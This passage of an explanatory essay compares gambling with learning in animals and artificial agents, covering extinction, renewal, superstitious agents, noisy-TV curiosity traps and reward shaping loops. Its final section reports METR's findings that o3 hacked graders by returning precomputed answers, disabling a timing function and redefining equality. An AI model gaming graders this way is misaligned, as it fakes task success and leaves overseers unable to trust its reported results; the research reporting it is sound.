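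The effect is less dependable when the same individual receives both reliable and unreliable rewards, as a gambler does in a room full of different machines. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) compares two experiments with opposite results. Kruse and Overmier taught rats to press one lever after a clicking sound and another after a tone. Correct presses always earned food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats kept choosing correctly for longer after the sound that had signalled unreliable food. Svartdal had people respond to sequences of button presses, with coloured lights that signalled how often a correct response would be confirmed. He found the usual effect between groups, but when the same people saw both lights, the more reliable feedback produced more persistent behaviour.

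Lowe and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the tasks differed. The rats had learned to press one particular lever when they half expected no food. After the food stopped, they expected none after either sound, which drew them to that lever every time. It was correct after one sound and wrong after the other. In Svartdal's task, the same response was correct for both lights, so expecting no feedback couldn't favour one over the other. If this is right, the rats' apparent persistence came partly from how the experimenters scored their choices. A more recent mouse study, *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025), found no significant difference in extinction between signals that had led to food 50% of the time and those that had led to it 100% of the time.

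### Detecting a change

The simple update rule predicts that an animal will stop responding sooner after intermittent reward than after constant reward, which is the reverse of the classic effect. Suppose a reward is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and an animal responds as long as its estimate is above 0.2. After constant reward, the estimate starts at 1 and takes 16 unrewarded responses to fall below 0.2. After reward on half the trials, it starts at 0.5 and takes 9.

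The effect makes more sense if the animal is trying to detect a change in the world. If a machine used to pay on 90% of plays, the probability of three losses in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001, so the machine has probably changed. If it paid on 10% of plays, it takes 66 losses in a row to reach the same probability. A single line of the slot machine Lobstermania pays on 5.1% of spins, so it takes 132 losses, or roughly ten minutes of play.

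A careful learner would also consider how often machines change. Suppose a player thinks there is a 1% chance that the machine stopped paying just before the losing run began. On the machine that paid 90% of the time, two losses raise this chance to about 50%. On the machine that paid 10% of the time, it takes 44 losses to reach the same level. Each loss is weaker evidence of a change when rewards were already unreliable, so it is reasonable to persist for longer.

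Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, favours an account of this kind, in which animals track rates of reward instead of adjusting a value after each rewarded or unrewarded attempt. He points out that animals don't need more rewards to learn a response when the rewards are unreliable. In a rival theory, the psychologist Abram Amsel proposed that unreliable rewards teach animals that success often follows the frustration of an unrewarded attempt, so frustration comes to make them keep trying.

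Neither account fully explains compulsive gambling, because the wins at a real slot machine never stop. Players lose money on average from the first play, so a player who correctly tracks the payouts should leave without waiting for them to change. Unreliable rewards can explain why a long losing run doesn't put a player off, but not why the player valued the game in the first place.

### Why an extinguished behaviour comes back

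Extinction often doesn't last. In the usual test, an animal learns a response in one setting, and the experimenter then withholds the reward in a second setting until the animal stops responding. Back in the first setting, the animal responds again, although there is still no reward. This effect is called *renewal*. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that researchers have found it in humans, rodents and pigeons.

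Renewal is hard to explain if extinction erases what the animal learned. A learner whose estimate had fallen to 0 in setting B would have no reason to respond in setting A. The old value must have survived, and the animal must have learned something new that applied mainly to setting B.

Modern theories describe this as inference about a hidden situation, or *latent cause*. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) gives the example of a light that predicts a shock. When the shocks stop, the learner may conclude that a different situation now applies and learn a separate value for the light there. An unsure learner might give the new situation a probability of 20% and the old one 80%, and update the light's value in each accordingly. Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, combine such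 beliefs with ordinary learning from prediction errors.

If a sudden change leads animals to infer a new situation, a gradual change should be less likely to do so, and the old value should then fall. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman et al., 2013) reports evidence for this in rats, whose fear was less likely to return when shocks became gradually rarer than when they stopped abruptly.

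Renewal may be one cause of relapse in gamblers. Someone who loses the urge to gamble at home or in a clinic may get it back on walking into a casino. But gamblers lose most of their money in the casino, where they originally learned the behaviour. Renewal can explain why they keep gambling there only if they treat winning and losing in the same casino as different situations.

### A learner that files its losses separately

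*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish, Jensen and colleagues, 2007) presents a model that can do this. One part learns the value of each action in each situation from prediction errors, as in the first section. The other part sorts observed cues into situations and can create a new situation when rewards stop coming.

After the rewards stop, the model assigns its unrewarded responses to a new situation and learns a low value for responding there. The high value stays attached to the old situation. If the original cues return, the model classifies the situation as the old one and starts responding again, an effect called renewal.

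The same sorting produces the partial reinforcement extinction effect if the time since the last reward is among the cues. After constant rewards, even a short gap is unfamiliar, so the model soon classifies it as a new situation. Long gaps are normal in the old situation if rewards were intermittent, so the model takes longer to switch. Gershman and colleagues confirm that this is why the 2007 model persists longer after intermittent rewards.

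Redish and colleagues argue that the model has implications for problem gambling. Sorting can make a losing game attractive. Suppose, for example, that a play costs 0.50 and pays 1 with a probability of 40%. The average result is 0.40 − 0.50, a loss of 0.10, and a learner with a single estimate of the game's value will discover this.

Suppose a learner sorts its wins into one situation and its losses into another. It values a play at +0.50 in the winning situation and −0.50 in the losing one. Both values are accurate, and further losses will never lower the winning situation's value, because the learner assigns them all to the losing situation. Its decision to bet therefore depends on how likely it thinks the winning situation is before each play. If it uses the true probability of 40%, it expects to lose 0.10, but if its estimate is above 50%, it will play.

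Here the learner wrongly divides a single random game into two kinds of game. This explanation differs from those based on dopamine and maximisation bias because the learner's prediction errors and its two estimates work correctly.

### Hindsight bias and the illusion of control

A learner that sorts its experiences in this way could also make two errors common among gamblers. One is *hindsight bias*, the feeling after an event that it was predictable. To assign a loss to a separate situation, the learner needs a cue that distinguishes it from the wins. A gambler might decide that the dealer had changed or that the machine had just paid somebody else. The loss then seems avoidable, and the gambler continues to believe in the game.

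The other is the *illusion of control*, an exaggerated belief in one's influence over an outcome. If the player can choose the distinguishing cue, such as a seat or when to press the button, choosing it seems to bring about the winning situation.

A player can easily find false cues by chance. Suppose a player has made five plays, won two, and could have noticed twenty irrelevant details, each with a 50% chance of appearing on each play. The chance that at least one detail perfectly separates the wins from the losses is about 72%. More plays would expose the false cue, but the player can then find another. To avoid this, a learner has to require more evidence before it creates a new situation, or test its explanations on plays that it didn't use to form them.

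Psychologists measure illusions of this kind with a *contingency judgment task*, in which people judge how strongly one event affects another. After the slot machine experiment, James and colleagues asked the same people to decide whether to give a fictional drug to each of a series of patients. Patients recovered 80% of the time with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 out of 100. People rated the drug substantially higher, though their ratings became more accurate as they saw more patients.

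The slot machine's payout frequency didn't affect these ratings, so unreliable rewards didn't create a general illusion of control, at least within one session. James and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people with gambling problems showed stronger illusions than others in this kind of task, but nobody knows whether the illusions led to the gambling or followed from it.

Many gamblers say they know they will lose. This is a serious difficulty for the model, because these gamblers don't seem to be mistaken about which situation they are in. The values guiding their choices may differ from what they sincerely say, much as someone with a phobia can know that a spider is harmless and still run away. But if the model's defenders discount what gamblers say for this reason, the superstitions gamblers report can't be strong evidence for the model either. The model fits gamblers who explain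 away their losses better than those who expect to lose and play anyway.

### Extinction and renewal in artificial agents

Whether an agent can behave like this depends on how it represents its situation. An agent that uses a lookup table with a fixed set of states can't add new states. If its states don't distinguish the two rooms of a renewal experiment, losses in room B erase the value it learned in room A. If the designer gives each room its own state, the value learned in room A survives, but the agent enters room B with no expectations, so there is nothing to extinguish there.

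Deep agents can learn for themselves to distinguish a context in which a choice brought extra reward from one in which it no longer did. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, trained DQN agents in a simulated T-shaped maze, using only camera images. During the first 300 trials, under red light, the left arm gave a much larger reward than the right. During the next 300, under white light, the extra reward was gone. The agents kept turning left for about 50 trials and then gradually lost the preference. When the red light returned, still without the extra reward, they chose the left arm 59% more often than at the end of the white-light trials. In the rat experiment on which the researchers based the simulation, the figure for untreated rats was 108%.

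Renewal depended on the size of the agents' *replay memory*, a store of past experiences on which an agent continues to train. When the memory held 5,000 experiences, the network still trained on the rewarded trials while it was learning that the reward had gone. To fit both sets of experiences, it had to represent the red and white mazes differently. When the memory held only 150, the old experiences soon dropped out. The new learning then overwrote the old, so these agents extinguished faster and showed no renewal.

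Walther and colleagues also ran the 2007 model in the maze, with simplified inputs. It too showed renewal, but unlike an animal, it either never stopped choosing the left arm or changed its behaviour on the first unrewarded trial, depending on the run. The model was designed for different tasks, so this doesn't refute its account of gambling, but it suggests that the sorting process is too abrupt.

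Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found renewal in a more detailed maze. The learned behaviour didn't return if the light stayed the same throughout, because extinction overwrote it. It also didn't return if the agents could train only on their last five trials, even when the colours of the light were as different as possible. When the behaviour did return, it gradually disappeared again as the agents went unrewarded in the original setting.

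These agents relapse when they return to the old setting, but a limited number of disappointing outcomes there ends the behaviour. This is an important difference from compulsive gambling, which can continue through years of losses in the same casino.

The researchers tested renewal, not the partial reinforcement extinction effect. To show that effect, an agent needs information about its recent rewards, which a single camera image doesn't provide. Recurrent networks could provide it because they carry information from one step to the next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who trained such a network on many related tasks. Afterwards, the network could adapt to a new task through its internal activity alone, and it learned faster when the environment was more changeable. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement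 Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) report several experiments suggesting that this activity works as a belief about which hidden situation the agent is in.

A recurrent agent trained on machines that sometimes stop paying should give up after fewer losses if the machine used to pay often. One trained on machines that stop paying and later start again should also come back to try again. An agent trained only on machines with fixed odds has no reason to do either. These predictions are based on how the agents work and still need to be tested in an experiment. Even if they prove correct, persisting would be the right policy on machines like those in the agent's training, and would be self-defeating only on machines that behaved differently.

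### Superstition in artificial agents

In 1948, Skinner reported that pigeons fed at regular intervals, regardless of what they did, developed odd rituals such as elaborate dances. He suggested that each bird happened to be moving in some way when food arrived, and then behaved as if that movement had produced the food.

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar finding in a video game called Invest. The player collects coins and can give some to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns a larger sum. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90.

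The researchers trained five agents with a common deep learning method. At first, the agents ran into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the bankers, because every investment begins with a loss of points, and their scores fell. Eventually all five learned to invest with the green banker, run to a far corner, wait there for the payout and run back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one.

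The corner has no effect on the payout. The routine is self-defeating by the standard of the agent's own reward, because an agent that waited beside the banker could reinvest at once. If the run back takes as long as the 30-step wait, the agent makes only half as many investments as it could. The agents averaged 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's future, scored 190.

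Bontrager and colleagues call the behaviour superstitious, but they also noticed that the run to the corner takes about as long as the green banker's delay. The agent may be using its position to keep track of time. In that case, reaching the corner does predict the payout, and the agent's only mistake is not discovering that the payout would come anyway. Giving the agent a visible timer, or changing the delay after training, would help decide between the two explanations. Either way, the agents are less like compulsive gamblers than they first appear, because their routine makes a profit even though it wastes time, while a gambler's ritual accompanies a bet that loses money on average.

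Language models can make a related mistake without taking any actions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients and asked them to rate a treatment's effectiveness. In every list, patients were just as likely to recover without the treatment as with it, so the correct rating was 0 out of 100.

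| Model | Median rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

The models clearly failed the task, but they may not share the human illusion. No people took the same version of the test, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that language models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would push every answer above the correct one. The researchers also didn't prompt the models to reason step by step. All three models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

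## Why do rewards for novelty and surprise trap agents in noise?

The agents in the previous sections learned from extrinsic rewards such as points, money or food. In many tasks these rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random may never find one, so designers often add an intrinsic reward for meeting something new or unexpected. The agent's total reward is then the extrinsic reward plus some multiple of the intrinsic one. This helps in many environments, but it can also keep an agent watching random events from which it learns nothing useful. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imaginary agent that never stops watching a TV full of static.

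### Novelty, surprise and information

*Novelty* measures how rarely the agent has met a situation. If N(s) is the number of times it has been in state s, one common formula, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) mention in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, is

novelty = 1/√N(s)

*Surprise* measures how unlikely the agent thought an event was. If the agent takes action a in state s, and its model gave the next state s′ a probability of p(s′ | s, a), then

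surprise = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

An event with a probability of ½ carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of ¼ carries 2 bits. In practice, many agents use the squared prediction error instead, which is the square of the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. (This is an error about what the agent observes, whereas the prediction error in earlier sections was about reward.)

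*Information gain* measures how much an event changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is considering several hypotheses h about how the world works, and an event changes the probability of each from b(h) to b′(h). Then

information gain = Σ b′(h) log₂ [b′(h)/b(h)]

where Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. If the event leaves every belief unchanged, the gain is zero.

A fair coin shows why the choice matters. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let q be the agent's prediction. Its average squared error is

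½(1 − q)² + ½q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

Learning can remove the second term by bringing q to 0.5, but it cannot bring the average below 0.25. The table is for an agent that started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and has seen heads on exactly half of its flips.

| Flips so far | Novelty of each face | Average squared error | Average surprise | Expected information gain from the next flip |
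|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.00072 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise could flip this coin forever, while one that seeks information would soon have almost no reason to continue. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule behind the table, which is that expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness of the event itself. That randomness remains however well the agent knows the world.

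The novelty of a coin flip also wears off, but only because there are just two outcomes. A screen of 200 pixels that are each randomly black or white can show 2²⁰⁰ different pictures, so practically every picture is new. An agent that counts how often it has seen each picture will find the screen as novel on the millionth visit as on the first.

The same arithmetic applies to the losing machine from the first section, which costs the player ten cents a play on average and pays out on 30% of plays. Each result carries an average of 0.88 bits of surprise, even for a player who knows the odds, so an agent that values surprise at more than about 11 cents a bit will play until it runs out of money. An agent that values information about the odds at $1 a bit, and looks one play ahead, will stop within about ten plays, because by then it values the next result at less than ten cents. The surprise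 seeker succeeds by the standard of its own reward, but it defeats the designer's purpose in adding that reward, which was to help the agent find something better.

### The agent with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with surprise as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agents got no reward for playing well, yet those using the best-performing version of the surprise reward outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a broken wall is harder to predict than a whole one. Losing the last life restores the familiar wall, so an agent that seeks surprise learns to stay alive.

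An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck when it can produce randomness for itself. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, a 2018 paper, presents a thought experiment in which an agent is looking for a valuable goal in a maze but also has a remote control that switches a television to a random picture. Every press brings another surprise, so the agent stays with the television. Burda and colleagues built a maze with such a television and found that it drastically slowed learning, although agents that trained for long enough sometimes reached the goal.

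Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too few examples, the event may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best prediction. Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore. The other causes matter for gambling because a process that is predictable in principle can still be noise to a particular learner. A slot machine's results come from a computer program, but no player could learn to predict them by watching the reels.

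Their remedy, random network distillation, changes what the agent has to predict. One neural network with fixed, random settings turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. These numbers depend only on the current picture, so it doesn't matter how unpredictable the next one is. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. But each new picture of static is still unfamiliar, and later experiments showed that static can trap these agents too.

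### Taking the noise out of the reward

If the trouble comes from unpredictable events, the agent can estimate how unpredictable each event is and subtract that from its reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the next observation and the variance of that observation. In its simplest form, the reward is

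squared prediction error − predicted variance

For the coin, this is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero. The researchers tested the method in small worlds of four or six rooms, with a noisy television that the agent's actions could trigger. Agents that subtracted the noise explored about as well as agents rewarded for the whole error when there was no television, and were the only ones that explored much of the world when there was one.

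Another approach rewards *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error as the model improves. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, soon after the first curious agents ran into the problem. The reward can still trap agents in noise if progress is measured on the same observation the model just learned from, even though no model can get better at predicting a fair coin. Suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, sees heads, and moves a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, which counts as progress. Every later flip produces a similar drop as long as the learning rate stays fixed, because the model moves towards whatever it saw last. Testing the model on fresh flips would show no progress on average.

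*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels. In the other half, every pixel was a new coin flip on each visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
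| Random network distillation, using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress on the step just taken | 2.94 |
| None, with random movement | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus learned noise | 1.86 |

Agents rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Agents rewarded for learning progress on the latest step did worse than agents that wandered at random. Bhaskara and Wang think this is because a single sample is unreliable. The false progress in the coin example is probably another reason. Random wandering does well here because the grid has no walls, so an agent easily drifts into the learnable half.

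The best method used a second network to predict how much error would remain after training. Its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the agent had learned the predictable patterns. The method also subtracts errors that the agent's model is too limited to remove, so the agent should stop exploring a slot machine's program as readily as it stops exploring the flips of a real coin.

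### Progress since 2025, and the remaining traps

Hou, An and Du (2025) proposed another fix for learning-progress rewards in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. A separate network predicts how large the previous model's error would usually be in a given situation, and the agent's reward is that prediction minus the current model's error. An unusual random picture therefore no longer counts as progress merely because the model has just trained on it. In a three-dimensional maze, their agents reached an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 places when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph, the best results in both noisy versions.

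In their simpler test, in which an agent drives a car around a valley, the new method was robust to noise but explored less when there was none. Without noise, it covered 76.5% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 91.2% for a method that rewards disagreement between several models. When the agent could trigger random observations, the new method covered 67.0% and the disagreement method 61.0%, but five runs per method are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference. Coverage for an older form of curiosity, which tries to ignore whatever the agent can't influence, fell from 90.9% to 12.8% because the agent's own actions caused the noise, so the method didn't filter it out.

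Rewarding disagreement between models works because models that see the same coin flips all learn to predict 0.5. The reward disappears once they agree, even though each model is still wrong about every flip. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, improved on this by also subtracting what the agent would already have learned from the earlier steps of a planned route. They compared seven methods on three tasks in which the agent had to open doors and move objects, and added random observations that depended on its actions. Five methods fell to almost no successes, while their own method and the older one based on disagreement alone kept solving the tasks.

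One of the five methods that failed multiplied disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the current attempt. Adding a second kind of curiosity can evidently undo the protection that the first provides. Another of the five had been the best method on one task without noise, succeeding about twice as often as the new method, so a designer who tested only in predictable worlds would have chosen it.

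Some rewards based on novelty or time still work in the presence of noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for reaching situations that its model of time did not predict covered an entire grid of 256 by 256 cells, including a region of random colours. Exact information gain would solve the problem in principle, but it is still hard to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues studied sequence models that, like language models, learn from the data in their input without retraining. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions can equal information gain in every environment. Such a reward can come close in simpler settings, where each result depends only on the action and some fixed unknown, as when a scientist picks the next experiment.

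Noise therefore still traps agents whose reward depends on raw unpredictability or on how new an observation looks, especially if the agents can produce the randomness themselves. Engineers have several workable fixes, though most of the tests used small mazes and video games.

### Do people get stuck in the same way?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, published in September 2025. They recruited 63 people through advertisements on the website of a Swiss university and analysed the results of 57. Each participant saw one image at a time with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. The world contained 61 such images, or states:

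- 6 formed a path towards the goals
- 2 were traps, from which the only way out led back to the start of the path
- 50 made up a random region with no rewards
- 3 were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs

One disk at the fourth image on the path led to a random image in the region of 50. There, two disks led to another random image and the remaining disk always led back to the path. To make sure everyone visited the region at least once, the researchers had whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth image lead there.

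Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals had different values, but not that the path practically always led to the same one. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The goal they kept reaching was worth 2 francs for 21 participants, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

After finding their goal once, people in the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a better one. They searched longest and spent the largest share of their time in the random region. Their searches did not get shorter over the four remaining rounds, though the evidence for this was moderate, favouring no decline over a steady change by 3.7 to 1. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they had found the most valuable goal.

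When the researchers later asked the participants to draw the connections between a selection of the images, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal, so the participants weren't simply lost.

The researchers then fitted four learning models to the choices. All four included a reward for money, and three added a reward for novelty, surprise or information gain. The novelty model fitted best in every group, followed by the information-gain model. By the final round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. It measured novelty as −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of past time spent in state s. Suppose someone has viewed 300 images, and each random image has come up twice while one on the path has come up 30 times. In base 2, each random image then has a novelty of 7.2 bits, and the one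 on the path has 3.3. Because the random region has 50 images, each stays fairly rare for a long time.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in the mind. The surprise and information models also roughly reproduced several of the patterns. The 2-franc group's persistence was partly reasonable, because the experimenters promised better goals in the instructions.

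The experiment shows even less about compulsive gambling. The researchers did not select anyone for gambling disorder, and participants could lose only time, not money, by exploring in the single session. They also excluded four people from the analysis who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. That rule is sensible for studying typical exploration, but researchers studying compulsive behaviour would want to look at those people. Some research suggests that people with gambling disorder explore less than others, as a later section discusses.

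Other experiments on how people respond to noise have more mixed results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 people guess where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. Players tended to leave a character when they stopped making progress and generally avoided extreme uncertainty.

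Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people choose among four guessing games about what monsters like to eat, one of which was completely random. People free to play as they liked chose the random game 23.4% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. People told to learn as much as possible for a test chose it 36.9% of the time. Models that included learning progress still fitted the choices best overall, but wanting to master every game apparently drew people to the random one, which nobody could master. Gamblers who believe a game of chance has a pattern may be in a similar position.

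### Pigeons that give up food for a signal

People in the Swiss experiment lost time because of the random region, and pigeons will give up food for information they can't use. In 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. The informative option showed one coloured light on 20% of trials, always followed by food, and a different light on the other 80%, never followed by food. The uninformative option also showed one of two lights, but food followed each half the time. The pigeons preferred the informative option, although it gave them less than half as much food.

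In 2011, Zentall and Stagner varied the amount of food instead. The informative option gave ten pellets on 20% of trials and none on the rest, an average of two, and coloured lights signalled which outcome was coming. The alternative always gave three pellets. The birds again chose the option with less food, but they switched to the three pellets when the lights no longer predicted the outcome. A taste for large prizes therefore can't explain the preference on its own, because the preference depended on the signals.

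The lights come after the choice, so the bird can't use them to get more food. A well-trained pigeon already knows the odds, so the lights only give it early news about the current trial. With a 20% chance of food, that news carries 0.72 bits of information, and the next trial creates the same uncertainty again. An agent with an intrinsic reward for early news would therefore never run out of it, unlike an agent that seeks information about how the world works.

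Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the attraction lies in looking forward to the reward. In their model, anticipation is itself rewarding, and a prediction error at the moment of the signal makes it stronger. A simplified version shows why the boost matters. Let a meal be worth 1. The light that promises food raises the expected food from 0.2 to 1, an error of 0.8. If anticipation adds k times that error, the two options are worth

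informative: 0.2 × (1 + 0.8k)

uninformative: 0.5

The bird should choose the informative option if k is above about 1.9. The bad light is disappointing, but there is no meal to look forward to, so this version adds no penalty for it. If anticipation instead increased the value of every expected meal by the same proportion, the bird would always choose the option with more food.

The model also predicts that early news becomes more attractive when the wait for the reward is longer, because there is more time to enjoy the prospect. Iigaya and colleagues found this in people waiting for pictures they might or might not get to see. A simpler explanation for the pigeons' choice is that they judge each option by the light that best predicts food and largely ignore how rarely that light appears. They would then be comparing certain food with a 50% chance of food.

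A standard reinforcement-learning agent values the two options at 0.2 and 0.5 of a meal, before any discount for the wait, and chooses the second. To make it behave like the pigeons, a designer would have to add a reward for anticipation or stop the bad light from lowering the agent's estimate of the first option's value.

### Do slot machines exploit the same preference?

A slot machine fixes the result when the player presses the button, and the reels then reveal it over a few seconds. Like the pigeon, the player can't do anything with the information. But an ordinary win arrives with its payout, so the player has little time to look forward to it. Bonus rounds are a closer match, because certain symbols announce a series of free spins that the machine then plays out one by one. The dopamine recordings described earlier don't settle the separate question of whether the uncertainty before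 the result is attractive in itself.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment published in 2012 by Mikaël Molet and colleagues. They gave people a version of the pigeons' choice, and those who said they gambled chose the rare, large prize more often than those who said they didn't. The gamblers were not diagnosed patients, and years of gambling could have produced their preference. They may also have liked large prizes more than the others did, with or without a signal.

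A better test would offer people two slot machines with the same delay before each payout. On one, a colour would reveal the result at once, and on the other the colours would mean nothing. If players chose the informative machine even when it paid back less, they would be giving up money for information they could not use. If anticipation is the cause, a longer delay should strengthen this preference. To link the preference to compulsive gambling, researchers would also have to find that it is stronger in people with gambling disorder and that it predicts who later develops the disorder.

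## Is an agent that exploits a flawed reward behaving like a gambler?

The curious agents in the previous section got stuck because noise kept giving them an intrinsic reward. Ordinary points can also trap an agent if the rules let it collect the same points again and again.

### Agents that circle for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent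 scored 20% more on average than human players.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an older case, in which an agent was supposed to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop. On each lap it earned the reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

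### Why the loop pays, and how to stop it

Engineers call this extra reward *reward shaping*. It helps when the goal is too far away for the agent to find by accident. A simplified version of the bicycle example shows what can go wrong. The agent rides between two places, Far and Near. Riding from Far to Near gives a reward of 1, and riding back gives none. From Near, the agent can also ride to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the ride. The discount factor is 0.99.

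An agent at Near that rides back and forth forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The goal is worth only 10, so the agent never finishes. With a discount factor below about 0.95, the loop would be worth less than 10 and the agent would ride to the goal. A higher discount factor also made Q-learning do worse at roulette, but there the agent's estimates were wrong. More experience won't help here because the estimates are already correct.

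Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this type to the form of the extra reward, and showed which form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 1 at Near and 0 at Far and at the goal. Riding to Near now earns 0.99, and leaving Near costs 1. Over a whole ride, almost everything cancels:

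[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

An agent that starts at Near therefore collects a total bonus of −1 whatever it does. Finishing is worth 10 − 1, or 9, and riding back and forth forever is worth −1. The difference is 10, the same as it would be with no bonus.

Suppose an engineer left the discount factor out of the formula and gave a reward of 1 for each approach and a penalty of 1 for each retreat. An agent starting at Far would still gain about 0.50 by riding back and forth forever, because each penalty comes one step after the reward before it and so is discounted more.

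Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience, whereas the boat's targets were a lasting source of reward.

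DeepMind (2020) describes those targets as a shaping reward of the unsafe kind. That seems right, but the formula alone would not have fixed the boat's behaviour, because it keeps badly chosen bonuses from undermining a correct reward but can't correct a wrong one. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, and the score did not directly reward getting round the course. If potential-based bonuses had replaced the target points, the agent would have had no reason to race until somebody added a reward for finishing.

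### Reward hacking in language models

Flawed rewards are a serious problem for language models. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can earn the reward by doing the task correctly or by exploiting a flaw in the grader.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, describes how OpenAI's model o3 fooled graders. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also switched off a function that the scoring system needed to time it properly. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the correct one.

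METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because the model could read the scoring code there. On one task in the second set, o3 hacked the reward in every run.

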